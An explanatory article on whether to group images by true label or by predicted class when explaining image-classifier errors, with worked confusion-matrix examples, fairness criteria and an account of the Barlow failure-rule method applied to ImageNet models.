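# Grouping images by predicted class or true label when explaining image-classifier errors

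## What are the two ways of grouping a classifier's images?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "fox". Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from example pictures. For each new picture, the network computes a score for every class, and the class with the highest score is the predicted class. The true label is the class recorded for the picture in the dataset, usually chosen by a human annotator. If the predicted class and the true label differ, the classifier has made an error.

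One way to find out why a classifier makes errors is to look for what the misclassified pictures have in common. For example, many of them might show an animal from behind or against snow. Researchers call a visual attribute like this a feature. They also use the word for the activation of a neural network unit that responds to such an attribute, which is the number the unit outputs for a given picture. Researchers can use activations to search thousands of pictures for snow without paying anyone to tag them.

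If half of the misclassified cats stand on snow, that means little until one knows what share of the correctly classified cats do too. So before asking about features, the analyst has to choose a set that contains both correctly classified and misclassified images. For the class "cat", the two natural choices are the images that really show cats and the images that the model assigned to "cat". In a reasonably good classifier, these sets share most of their images, but they have no errors in common, because any image in both is a cat that the model classified correctly.

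Both groupings need only a predicted class and a true label for each image, so the choice between them arises for every kind of classifier now in use. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds that work very differently inside, using photographs from 625 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the standard dataset for this task. EVA-02, a network that learned from ImageNet's own labels, matched the dataset's label on 90.1% of the images. The best version of SigLIP 2, which matches pictures to written class names, reached 84.1%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose chatbot model from 2024, reached 76.4% by picking one name from a list of all 1,000.

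### A confusion matrix for 250 images

Suppose a test set holds 100 cats, 100 dogs and 50 foxes, and a classifier has assigned each image to one of the three classes. A confusion matrix is the table that counts the results, here with a row for each true label and a column for each predicted class. (Some authors swap rows and columns, so it is worth checking before reading one.)

| True label | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted fox | Total |
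|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| Dog | 10 | 85 | 5 | 100 |
| Fox | 20 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 110 | 110 | 30 | 250 |

The diagonal cells, 80, 85 and 20, hold the correct predictions. They add up to 185 of 250, an accuracy of 74%. The other six cells hold the 65 errors.

The cat row is the **label group** for cat, which contains all images whose true label is cat, whatever the model predicted. The model assigned 20 of its 100 images to other classes. Each of these is a **miss** for cat, also called a false negative. The recall for cat is the share of the label group that the model got right, which is 80/100, or 80%.

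The cat column is the **prediction group** for cat, which contains all images that the model classified as cat, whatever their true label. It has 110 images, of which 80 show cats, 10 show dogs and 20 show foxes. The 30 images of dogs and foxes are **false alarms**, or false positives, for cat. The precision for cat is the share of the prediction group that shows cats, which is 80 out of 110, or 72.7%.

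In symbols, let $n_{ij}$ be the number of images with true label $i$ and predicted class $j$. For a class $c$,

$$\text{recall}_c = \frac{n_{cc}}{\sum_j n_{cj}}, \qquad \text{precision}_c = \frac{n_{cc}}{\sum_i n_{ic}}.$$

Recall and precision have the same numerator. As *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) points out, they differ only in the denominator, which is the row total for recall and the column total for precision.

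Geographers who check maps made from satellite images have their own names for these fractions. Stehman (2020), in *Ground Verification and Accuracy Assessment*, uses "producer's accuracy" for recall, the share of real forest that the map shows as forest, and "user's accuracy" for precision, the share of mapped forest that really is forest. Someone standing on a patch that the map marks as forest cares about user's accuracy, since knowing how much forest the map missed elsewhere doesn't help them.

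### The same correct images, different errors

The 80 correctly classified cats belong to both groups. An analyst who switches from cat's label group to its prediction group keeps these 80 images but replaces the misclassified cats with images of other classes misclassified as cats.

The label group contains 100 images of cats, of which the model recognized 80, classified 15 as dogs and classified 5 as foxes. The prediction group contains the same 80 recognized cats, along with 10 dogs and 20 foxes that the model classified as cats. A search for features associated with error therefore compares cats with other cats in the label group and cats with other animals in the prediction group, although either search could loosely be described as "explaining the model's cat errors".

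The other two classes work the same way:

| Class | Label group | Misses | Recall | Prediction group | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100 | 20 | 80% | 110 | 30 | 72.7% |
| Dog | 100 | 15 | 85% | 110 | 25 | 77.3% |
| Fox | 50 | 30 | 40% | 30 | 10 | 66.7% |
| Sum | 250 | 65 | | 250 | 65 | |

The model misclassifies 30 of the 50 foxes, by far its worst result, but none of those 30 images are in fox's prediction group. That group contains the 20 foxes that the model got right, plus 5 cats and 5 dogs. The 30 misclassified foxes are in the prediction groups of cat and dog, where they count as false alarms.

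The imbalance can be larger than this in real classifiers. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) reports a network that sorts eye scans into four classes: healthy eyes, drusen (deposits under the retina), CNV (abnormal growth of blood vessels) and DME (swelling caused by diabetes). It made 543 errors on its test scans. By true label, 268 of these were CNV, 180 were healthy eyes, 60 were DME and 35 were drusen. The network correctly identified about 96% of the drusen scans (its recall for that class), but 285 of the 1,137 scans it classified as drusen had a different true label. An analyst studying drusen would therefore have 35 errors to explain when grouping by true label and 285, about eight times as many, when grouping by predicted class.

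Unlike grouping by true label, grouping by predicted class requires only the model and the images, because the predicted class comes from the model's scores alone. A clinic could pull out every scan that the network assigned to drusen last month before any doctor had looked at them. It would still need the true labels to tell which of those scans were errors. Counting false alarms takes less labeling than counting misses. To count cat's false alarms in the example, someone has to check whether each of the 110 images predicted as cat shows a cat. To count cat's misses, that person also has to find the 20 cats among the other 140 images.

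### Every error is a miss and a false alarm

In the table above, the misses and the false alarms each add up to 65. The totals match because each image has one true label and one predicted class, so every error counts once as a miss for the true class and once as a false alarm for the predicted class. For example, a fox that the model classified as a cat is a miss for fox and a false alarm for cat.

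An analyst who adds up the errors in all the label groups and all the prediction groups therefore gets 130, twice the real number. Within a single class, no error is counted twice, so cat's 20 misses and 30 false alarms are 50 different images. Errors are counted twice when someone adds these totals across classes, for example to claim how many errors an analysis of every label group and every prediction group "explained".

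*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) uses the same fact in a small theorem, which states that precision and recall both equal accuracy if the counts of all classes are pooled before computing them. In the example, pooled precision and pooled recall are both 185 / (185 + 65), or 74%. The two groupings therefore give different results only at the level of individual classes. The pooled figure can also be much higher than the recall of a particular class. In a constructed example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), the pooled figure is 80%, while one of the three classes has a recall of 50%.

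The symmetry holds only if the model always answers with exactly one class from the list. Networks that compute a score for each class do this automatically, but chatbot models sometimes don't. Kisel and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered with a name that was not on the list for 5.3% of images, and LLaVA-OneVision, another model from 2024, for 26.8%. Such an image still counts as a miss in its label group, but it belongs to no prediction group, so it isn't a false alarm for any class. They replaced each of these answers with the listed class name closest to it in meaning, as measured by a text model. This restores the symmetry, but some images are then in a prediction group because of the replacement rule.

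### Confusion pairs

A **confusion pair** is the set of images in one off-diagonal cell of the matrix, which all have the same true class and the same wrong predicted class. The largest in the example is fox→cat, with 20 images. These images belong to both fox's label group and cat's prediction group, and they make up two thirds of fox's misses and two thirds of cat's false alarms.

Confusion pairs are directional, so the 15 cats the model classified as dogs and the 10 dogs it classified as cats form separate pairs with no images in common. With $K$ classes there are $K(K-1)$ pairs, which gives 6 for three classes and 999,000 for ImageNet's thousand. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so nearly all of its pairs must be empty or close to it. A confusion pair also contains only errors, so an analyst who wants to compare failures with successes must add correct images from the label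 group, the prediction group or both.

In practice, errors bunch up in a few pairs. For the eye-scan network, CNV→drusen alone has 176 scans. How serious that sounds depends on the denominator:

| The 176 CNV scans assigned to drusen, as a share of | |
|---|---|
| all CNV scans | 4.7% |
| all misses for CNV | 65.7% |
| all scans assigned to drusen | 15.5% |
| all false alarms for drusen | 61.8% |

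There is some evidence that classes one model confuses are also harder for other models to tell apart. Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o a four-way multiple-choice test on 625 images, one per class. It chose the dataset's label 99.6% of the time when the wrong options were random, but 90.7% of the time when they came from EVA-02's confusion matrix. Because GPT-4o is a very different system from EVA-02, this suggests that part of the difficulty lies in the images and the class definitions. The other language models they tested on images showed a similar decline, though all the confusions came from EVA-02.

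### Why analysts take one class at a time

Different classes fail at different rates and for different reasons, which is an objection to pooling all 250 images and looking for features associated with error.

Birchfield (2026) gives an example in *Introduction to Computer Vision*. He trained a small network on photographs of cats, dogs, automobiles and trucks, with 400 training images for each class except trucks, which had 90. On a test set with 150 images per class, accuracy was 50.3%, about twice what guessing would achieve. But recall was 89% for automobiles and 9% for trucks. Of the 150 trucks, the model labeled 103 as automobiles and 13 as trucks. Precision for trucks was still 72%, because 13 of the 18 images the model labeled as trucks were trucks. Someone who looked only at the images predicted to be trucks would find five errors and might not look further.

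The classifier also confused cats and dogs, labeling 68 cats as dogs and 47 dogs as cats, although both classes had their full share of training images. Birchfield attributes the truck errors to scarce data and the cat and dog errors to the animals' similarity. He leaves retraining with 400 trucks, which would check this, as an exercise for the reader, so his reading of the matrix is plausible but untested. If it is right, searching for features across all 298 errors at once would mix two unrelated problems.

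Recall differs between classes even when they have equal numbers of training images. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, show this on ImageNet, treating its classes as balanced. For ResNet-50, a network design from 2015, recall was 100% for the best class and 16% for the worst. They also sorted the classes into thirds by recall for a stronger network, a vision transformer with a pretraining method from 2022. Its overall accuracy was 80.4%, but recall averaged 94.5% in the easiest third of classes and 62.7% in the hardest. Sorting by measured recall exaggerates such a gap a little, because a class with 50 test images can score high or low by chance. For a typical class, this effect is about six percentage points, far too little to produce a gap of 32.

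The hard classes also tend to stay hard when the network changes. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) reports results for seven variants of a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, each with an overall accuracy of about 91%. In every variant, cat was the worst class, with recall between 74.5% and 80.2%, and confusion between cats and dogs was the most common error. Recall for ships, trucks and automobiles stayed above 94%. Because the variants are similar, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent designs would be.

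In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) describe Barlow, their method for finding features associated with error. Barlow uses both label groups and prediction groups. They gave variation between classes as one reason for working class by class.

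## What does a feature's link with failure mean in each group?

Barlow ranks features by mutual information. Within one group of images, this measures how much knowing a feature's value helps predict whether the classifier got an image wrong.

The model missed 20 of the 100 images in cat's label group, so an image drawn at random from the group has a 20% chance of being an error. This is the **base error rate**, the share of errors in the group before it is split by a feature. Now suppose that 40 of the cats stand on snow and that 16 of the 20 errors are among them. The error rate is then 40% on snow and 4 in 60, or 6.7%, elsewhere, so knowing whether a cat is on snow helps predict whether the model missed it. Mutual information is the average amount by which this knowledge reduces uncertainty about the error, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Here uncertainty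 falls from 0.72 bits to 0.60, so the mutual information between snow and error is 0.12 bits.

In symbols, let $f$ be the feature and let $E$ be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Then

$$I(f;E) = H(E) - H(E\mid f), \qquad H(E) = -\sum_{e} P(E=e)\log_2 P(E=e),$$

where $H(E\mid f)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once $f$ is known. The result is zero if the error rate is the same with and without the feature. It has no sign, so "snow" and "no snow" get the same value, and the analyst has to look at the two error rates to see which one goes with failure.

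### What stays constant in each group

Let $Y$ be the true class and $\hat Y$ the predicted class. In the label group for class $c$, every image has $Y=c$, so an error occurs exactly when $\hat Y$ is something other than $c$. Therefore

$$I(f;E\mid Y=c) = I(f;\mathbf 1[\hat Y=c]\mid Y=c),$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The two sides are equal because, within this group, $E$ is just $1-\mathbf 1[\hat Y=c]$, and mutual information doesn't depend on which outcome carries which number. In the prediction group, $\hat Y=c$ for every image, and the same step gives

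$$I(f;E\mid \hat Y=c) = I(f;\mathbf 1[Y=c]\mid \hat Y=c).$$

A search in a label group finds features that are associated with how the model responds to real members of the class, while a search in a prediction group finds features that distinguish real members from images the model wrongly assigned to the class.

Deleting every dog and fox from the test set would leave cat's label group and every link in it unchanged, but it would remove all the errors from cat's prediction group. Replacing the classifier with a very different one that assigned the same 110 images to cat would leave every link in cat's prediction group unchanged.

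Singla and colleagues give an example from each grouping for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Among images labeled "purse", the error rate was about 11 percentage points above the base rate when a unit that responds to buckles had a low activation. Among images the model classified as Rhodesian ridgeback, a dog breed, the error rate was also about 11 points above the base rate when a unit that responds to dog collars had a low activation. They describe both features as important for correct predictions, but note that the links are correlations.

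For the buckle, that description fits the identity above. All the images show purses, and the model misclassified the ones without a visible buckle more often. The collar is different because the model predicted "ridgeback" for every image in that group. The link means that the dogs with collars in that group were more often actually ridgebacks.

A classifier that ignores collars can produce this pattern. Suppose it predicts ridgeback for 100 images, of which 80 show ridgebacks and 20 show other breeds. Half of the ridgebacks wear collars, but only one in five of the other dogs does. Then 44 images show a collar, and 4 of them (9%) are errors. Of the 56 without a collar, 16 (29%) are errors. By contrast, a classifier that predicted ridgeback only for dogs with collars would show no link, because every image in its prediction group would have a collar.

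A link in a label group is closer to the model's behavior, but it doesn't prove a cause either. Purses without a visible buckle might more often be soft bags or take up less of the picture, and the model might miss them for that reason instead. The buckle feature also came from a second network, a robust model (one trained to resist small adversarial changes to images), so the classifier under study may have no unit that responds to buckles. Finding out whether a missing buckle causes the errors takes an experiment, such as editing the buckle out of the picture.

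### The "A or B" and "A and B" classifiers

In a set of 100 images, an object A and a background B each appear in half the images, independently of each other, so 25 images have both, 25 have only A, 25 have only B and 25 have neither. The true label is "yes" if an image has A. One classifier outputs "yes" if an image has A or B, and another outputs "yes" only if it has both. Each makes 25 errors, for an accuracy of 75%.

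| | "A or B" | "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| **Label group** | 50 images | 50 images |
| Error rate with B | 0% | 0% |
| Error rate without B | 0% | 100% |
| Mutual information of B and error | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| **Prediction group** | 75 images | 25 images |
| Error rate with B | 50% | 0% |
| Error rate without B | 0% | no such images |
| Mutual information of B and error | 0.25 bits | 0 bits |

The first classifier finds every A, so its label group has no errors to explain. Its 25 errors are the images with only the background, which appear as false alarms in the prediction group. The second classifier never raises a false alarm, but it misses every A that lacks the background. Both classifiers depend on the background, but each one's errors reveal this in only one of the two groups.

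The "A or B" classifier's errors appear in the label group for the other class, "A absent". In that group, all 25 images with B are errors and none of the 25 without B are. An analyst who checked both label groups would catch this. But with a thousand classes, the false alarms for one class can be spread across many label groups, each of which may hold only one or two.

In the first classifier's prediction group, feature A ranks above B. It has 0.92 bits of mutual information with error because an image in that group is a false alarm if it lacks A. Searching a prediction group for features linked to error can therefore rank the class's own object first, which is little help because that link is true by definition.

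The link between B and error in that group is also absent from the full set of 100 images, where A is equally common with and without B. Among the images that received a "yes", A appears in half of those with B and in all of those without it, because an image without B needed A to get a "yes". This is collider bias, in which selecting images by a common effect of two independent causes makes the causes look related. Selection can also hide a link. *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a model predicts equal pay for Black and white employees with the same education within each suburb. Across both suburbs, it predicts more than $50,000 for two thirds of the white employees and one third of the Black ones.

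In the toy example, the link in the prediction group correctly indicates that the model uses B. In the collar example, the link already existed in the test set before the model's predictions selected any images. An analyst with labels for the whole test set can check whether the feature is also associated with the class there, but can't distinguish the two cases from the prediction group alone.

### Both patterns in real models

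In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) describe classifiers that behave like "A or B". Their main example is a model that outputs "hummingbird" for images with a hummingbird or a bird feeder. A feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training images of hummingbirds. They collected web photographs of feeders with no hummingbird, and four ImageNet models classified some of them as hummingbirds.

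They point out that such a fault need not lower test accuracy. If the test set has no images of feeders without hummingbirds, the model cannot make this error there, and the group of images predicted as hummingbird won't reveal the fault either. As an older example of the opposite fault, they cite a classifier that failed to recognize a cow on a beach because the usual grass was missing.

Models that answer questions about pictures can have both faults at once. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (*SpurLens*, 2025) sorted images into the same four sets as the toy example and asked models whether an object was present. Llama-3.2 recognized fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random images.

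Recognition by GPT-4o-mini, also from 2024, fell from 88.0% to 67.6% on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, when the background cue was missing. When a cue was present, the model's rate of false reports rose 26-fold. The method picks the cue with the largest effect for each object, so a typical cue would matter less. Hosseini and colleagues report significant effects in every model they tested, including Qwen-3.5-9B from 2026.

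Both of their measures group images by true label. Recognition uses only images with the object, and false reports use only images without it, so each measure describes how the model responds to one kind of image. Neither gives the share of the model's "hydrant" answers that are wrong, because that share also depends on how common streets without hydrants are.

### Necessary and sufficient features

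B is sufficient for a "yes" if the model outputs "yes" whenever B is present, and necessary if the model never outputs "yes" without B. In the "A or B" classifier, B is sufficient but not necessary, while in the "A and B" classifier it is necessary but not sufficient.

Every image in a label group contains the object, so if the misses all lack some feature, the model may need that feature in addition to the object. The model predicted "yes" for every image in a prediction group, so if the false alarms share a feature, the model may be able to use it in place of the object.

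*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) turns the two conditions into probabilities. B's sufficiency is the share of images with B that get a "yes", and its necessity is the share of "yes" images that have B. The paper compares these to precision and recall. If someone used B's presence to predict the model's "yes" outputs, the precision of those predictions would be B's sufficiency and their recall would be B's necessity.

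They also give causal versions, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which concern what would happen if someone changed the image. Since the rules of the toy classifiers are known, all four quantities can be worked out:

| | "A or B" | "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images with B that get "yes" (sufficiency) | 100% | 50% |
| Share of "yes" images that have B (necessity) | 67% | 100% |
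| Chance that adding B turns a "no" into a "yes" | 100% | 50% |
| Chance that removing B turns a "yes" into a "no" | 50% | 100% |

The first two rows can be calculated from counts alone, while the last two depend on how the model works. The two pairs roughly agree here because A and B are independent and the rules are simple. They disagree for the classifier that ignores collars, since 44% of its "ridgeback" images have a collar but removing the collars would change none of its answers.

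Whether a feature is sufficient also depends on the rest of the image. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found a small set of pixels in a photograph of a ladybug that still made a ResNet-50 output "ladybug" when the rest was masked. Restoring a few more pixels changed the output to "eft", a young newt, although the whole photograph gave "ladybug". A real network therefore need not follow a fixed "or" rule, even for one picture.

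Finding a sufficient feature does not show that the model needed it. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) points out that, when explaining a single prediction, a set of features can be enough to preserve the model's output while the rest of the input also contains important features. For example, if an image has both the object and the background, the "A or B" classifier still answers "yes" when either one is removed.

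### Separation and sufficiency

Researchers who study discrimination by algorithms face the same choice between holding the truth constant and holding the prediction constant. They compare groups of people, where an analyst of image errors compares images with and without a feature. Two of their standard criteria appear in *Classification* (2023), a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. With $R$ for the model's prediction or score, and with the feature $f$ in place of a person's group, they are

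$$\text{separation: } R\perp f\mid Y, \qquad \text{sufficiency: } Y\perp f\mid R.$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". Under separation, the model's output has no link with the feature among images with the same true class. Under sufficiency, the true class has no link with the feature among images with the same output, so once the output is known, the feature doesn't help guess the true class. This meaning is different from that of "sufficient condition" above.

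According to *Classification*, Anne Cleary proposed a test closely related to sufficiency in the 1960s, when she studied whether college aptitude tests were biased. An aptitude score passed her test if knowing a student's group didn't improve a linear model's prediction of the outcome from the score. Richard Darlington stated relaxed versions of sufficiency and separation in 1971. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro introduced separation to machine learning in 2016 under the name "equalized odds".

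*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella et al., 2026) associates separation with the perspective of the person being evaluated and sufficiency with that of the decision maker. For images, the owner of a cat that lives in the snow would want to know whether the model will miss it, while someone with a folder of images the model labeled "cat" would want to know whether to distrust the snowy ones.

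If a feature has no link with error in a label group, recall is the same with and without the feature. This condition is weaker than separation. Suppose the model misclassifies 10 of 50 cats on snow, all 10 as foxes, and 10 of 50 cats on grass, all 10 as dogs. The background has zero mutual information with error, but it determines which error the model makes. Grazioso and colleagues therefore define one measure for equal recall and another for equal rates of each kind of confusion. If a feature has no link with error in a prediction group, precision is the same with and without it. They call this predictive parity and extend it from two classes to many.

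The same predictions can satisfy one criterion and violate the other. A well-known example is COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. As Grazioso and colleagues recount, the news organization ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were classified as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer replied that the scores were equally predictive for both groups. Both claims can be true because ProPublica compared defendants with the same outcome, while the developer compared defendants with the same prediction.

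This conflict is almost unavoidable. For a classifier with two classes, *Classification* proves that separation and sufficiency cannot both hold if the feature is related to the true class and the classifier raises any false alarms. To see why, suppose separation holds, so that recall $t$ and the false-alarm rate $u$ are the same with and without the feature. If a share $p$ of the images with the feature belong to the class, precision for those images is

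$$\frac{t\,p}{t\,p+u\,(1-p)}.$$

Precision rises with $p$ when $t$ and $u$ are above zero. So if the class is more common among images with the feature than among those without it, precision must differ too, as happened with the collars.

With two classes, there are two label groups and two prediction groups. The theorem implies that if a feature is related to the class and the model raises false alarms, the feature must be linked with error in at least one of these four groups, however the model works. Finding such a link is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature, especially if the analyst searched all four groups for it.

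### Scores within a prediction group

All images in a prediction group share a predicted class, but their scores can differ widely. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph as a wash basin with a confidence of 0.60. A selected part of the photograph gave the same class at 0.757, and a much smaller part gave it at 0.04. An analyst can therefore still study the model's response within a prediction group by checking which features go with high or low scores.

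Scores also help explain a feature's link with error. Suppose a model assigns 100 images to "cat", 50 of them on snow, and gives each a score of 0.9 or 0.6. The scores are calibrated on both backgrounds, meaning that 90% of the images with a score of 0.9 really show cats, as do 60% of those with 0.6. If 40 of the snowy images but only 10 of the others score 0.6, we would expect 17 errors on snow and 8 elsewhere. Snow is then linked with error in the prediction group, with an expected error rate of 34% compared with 16% for other backgrounds, but it doesn't help predict errors once the score is known.

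Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, equate sufficiency with this kind of calibration within each subgroup. In the example, sufficiency holds for the scores but not for the predicted class. The model gave lower scores to images it was more likely to misclassify, so a rule that sent low-scoring images to a person would catch many of the errors. If instead snowy images with a score of 0.9 were wrong 40% of the time, the rule would miss those errors. An analyst who recorded only the predicted class could not tell these two situations apart.

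## What happened when both groupings were applied to the same ImageNet models?

The purse and ridgeback examples come from an experiment in which Singla and colleagues ran the same search on the label groups and the prediction groups of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, for both a standard ResNet-50 and a robust one. The results appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021 and describe models of that time, but the comparison is unusually direct because the classifier, dataset and search method stayed the same while the grouping changed.

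### How Barlow finds a failure rule

They named the method after the perceptual psychologist Horace Barlow and took the idea from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to trace a breakdown to combinations of causes. For one group of images, it works like this:

1. Run every image through a robust ResNet-50 and record the activations of the 2,048 units in the layer just before the class scores. Each unit is a candidate feature.
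2. Mark each image as an error or a correct answer for the classifier under study, which may be a different network.
3. Compute the mutual information between each feature and error, and keep the top 20 features.
4. Build a decision tree that predicts error from these 20. A decision tree splits the images by yes-or-no questions, such as whether unit 1456 is below 0.3641, and the final subsets are its leaves. The trees have a depth of at most three, meaning that no image passes through more than three questions, so that people can read them.
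5. Keep a leaf if its error rate exceeds the group's base error rate by more than a margin δ, and if its **error coverage**, the share of the group's errors that fall in the leaf, exceeds a threshold τ.

In the main experiment, the margin δ was 10 percentage points and the coverage threshold τ was 20%. Without the coverage threshold, a leaf with only three images, all misclassified, would count as a failure mode. The margin excludes leaves that contain many errors only because they contain most of the images.

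The resulting rule identifies a unit only by number, so someone has to work out what the unit responds to. Barlow shows that person the six images that activate the unit most, heatmaps of where the unit responds in each, and copies of the images altered to raise its activation. The alterations exaggerate details such as a buckle or a collar. Altering images this way with a standard network usually produces patterns that people can't interpret, so Barlow takes its features from a robust model even when the classifier under study is a standard one.

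### Average leaf error rate

The published figures for "purse" fit a group of 1,300 images, the usual size of an ImageNet training class, with these counts:

| Activation of the buckle unit | Images | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3641 | 615 | 257 | 41.8% | 64.1% |
| 0.3641 or higher | 685 | 144 | 21.0% | 35.9% |
| All purses | 1,300 | 401 | 30.8% | 100% |

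If the buckle unit were unrelated to error, a subset of 615 purses would typically have an error rate within a point or two of the base rate. A gap of 11 points is about eight standard deviations, which is too large to attribute to chance even with 2,048 units to choose from.

Yet by the usual standards for decision trees, this one is worthless. Most purses in both leaves are correct answers, so the tree would predict "correct" for every image and detect none of the 401 errors. Singla and colleagues therefore score a tree $T$ by its **average leaf error rate**, or ALER, which weights each leaf's error rate (ER) by its error coverage (EC):

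$$\text{ALER}(T)=\sum_{l}\text{ER}(l)\times\text{EC}(l).$$

For purses, the ALER is 0.4179 × 0.6409 + 0.210 × 0.3591, or 0.3433, against a base rate of 0.3085. If you pick one of the 401 errors at random, the leaf it is in has an error rate of 34.3% on average. At least one leaf must have an error rate as high as the ALER, since an average can't exceed its largest member.

The gain over the base rate has a simple form. Let $b$ be the base rate, and let $p_l$ and $r_l$ be a leaf's share of the images and its error rate. The leaf's coverage is then $p_l r_l/b$, and a little algebra gives

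$$\text{ALER}(T)-b=\frac{1}{b}\sum_l p_l\,(r_l-b)^2.$$

The gain is the variance of the leaf error rates divided by the base rate. It can't be negative, and splitting a leaf further can't reduce it. Singla and colleagues report that deeper trees scored higher. But some increase is guaranteed when a tree is scored on the images used to build it, so this result doesn't show that the extra rules would hold for new images.

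### Purses without buckles and ridgebacks without collars

For images the model classified as Rhodesian ridgeback, the base error rate was 20.9%. It rose to 31.8% in the leaf where the collar unit had low activation. That leaf held about 30% of the images and 46% of the errors, and the error rate in the rest of the group was about 16%. The ALER was 0.2337, a gain of 2.4 percentage points over the base rate, compared with 3.5 for purses.

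The ridgeback errors are false alarms, presumably mostly images of other dogs. These false alarms were more common when the collar unit's activation was low, so the collar result is not evidence that collars trigger them.

The result doesn't clear collars of blame either. Suppose a model recognizes 900 ridgebacks, 700 of them with collars, and is twice as likely to mistake another dog for a ridgeback if that dog wears a collar:

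| | With collar | Without collar |
|---|---|---|
| Ridgebacks classified as ridgeback | 700 | 200 |
| Other dogs in the test set | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Other dogs classified as ridgeback | 100 | 50 |
| Error rate in the prediction group | 12.5% | 20% |

Collars cause extra false alarms here, yet the error rate in the ridgeback prediction group is lower with a collar than without one. This is because real ridgebacks outnumber the dogs mistaken for them, and most of the real ridgebacks wear collars. To test whether collars cause false alarms, one would compare dogs of other breeds with and without collars, including dogs that were not predicted to be ridgebacks.

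This matters for the repairs that Singla and colleagues propose. They sort failures into spurious correlations, where the model relies on something unrelated to the object, and overemphasized features, where it relies too heavily on one real part of the object. Both describe misses, in which the model fails on an image of the class because the feature is absent. But two of their five leading examples, the collar and the markings on syringes, come from prediction groups. For ridgebacks, they suggest adding training images without collars. That would help if the model missed ridgebacks without collars, but the collar rule measures false alarms instead. Adding pictures of other breeds without collars seems a more direct remedy for those.

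### Rules about missing features

In their appendix, Singla and colleagues list 44 rules from trees of depth one, 11 for each combination of classifier and grouping. All 22 rules from prediction groups flag low activation, but so do 21 of the 22 from label groups, so the pattern isn't unique to prediction groups. Singla and colleagues selected these examples for display, so the counts don't show how common the pattern is across the thousand classes.

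Many of the flagged units respond to the object itself or to part of it. Examples from the prediction groups are tentacles for king crab, long hairy ears for saluki (a dog breed) and a cylindrical hole for paper towel. It isn't surprising that an image classified as a king crab is more often something else when no crab legs are visible. Object A ranked first in the toy "A or B" classifier for the same reason. A shortcut like the bird feeder that sets off "hummingbird" would appear as a rule with high activation, and none of the 22 has that form. (A shortcut that causes no errors in the images at hand would not appear at all.)

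The one exception among the 44 is the label group for maillot, a type of swimsuit. The standard model missed 65.9% of maillots overall and 75.6% of those that strongly activated a unit responding to water. Singla and colleagues count both water and the greenery around monasteries as spurious correlations. The model missed monasteries more often when greenery was absent, but it missed maillots more often when water was present, so it can't simply have needed water to recognize a maillot. The maillot label is also doubtful, because ImageNet has two overlapping classes called "maillot", as Neuhaus and colleagues note. Another of Barlow's examples, "tiger cat", has a labeling problem too, as *ChannelExplorer* (2025) reports tigers among the images with that label.

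### How often each grouping produced a usable rule

For every class, Singla and colleagues took the leaf with the largest product of error rate and error coverage and checked whether it passed both thresholds. The table gives the share of classes for which it did:

| Classifier | Tree depth | Label groups | Prediction groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 59.6% | 21.1% |
| Standard | 3 | 90.0% | 64.9% |
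| Robust | 1 | 97.7% | 78.7% |
| Robust | 3 | 89.9% | 80.4% |

Label groups did better in all four rows. The gap is largest for the standard model with a single split, where 596 label groups gave a usable rule, compared with 211 prediction groups. The gap shrinks to less than ten percentage points for the robust model with depth-three trees.

The deeper trees did worse in one case, where the share for the robust model's label groups fell from 97.7% to 89.9%. A tree of depth three can have eight leaves, so the errors are probably spread over more leaves and the top leaf more often falls short of 20% coverage.

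These shares depend partly on how often the model is wrong in each group. In the displayed examples for the standard model, the median base error rate is 36% for label groups and 11% for prediction groups. To reach the margin of 10 percentage points, the error rate has to rise by little more than a quarter from 36%, but almost double from 11%. If the thousand classes differed in the same way, the margin alone would favor label groups.

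Singla and colleagues also compared the two groupings by ALER minus the base rate. Label groups scored higher for both classifiers and at both depths, which they report held "even when BER [base error rate] is similar". This comparison is better evidence than the shares in the table, because at equal base rates a higher score can only come from leaves whose error rates differ more.

### Why label groups might give better trees

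Singla and colleagues don't explain the difference. A likely reason is that the features describe what drives the model's predictions better than they describe what the model failed to detect, but this is an inference that the researchers did not test.

In a label group, the tree has to predict the model's answer. The tree's features are activations of a network trained on the same labeled photographs as the model, so they probably reflect much of the evidence behind the model's scores. The robust model's class scores are weighted sums of those 2,048 activations, so the activations and weights together determine its answer to every image.

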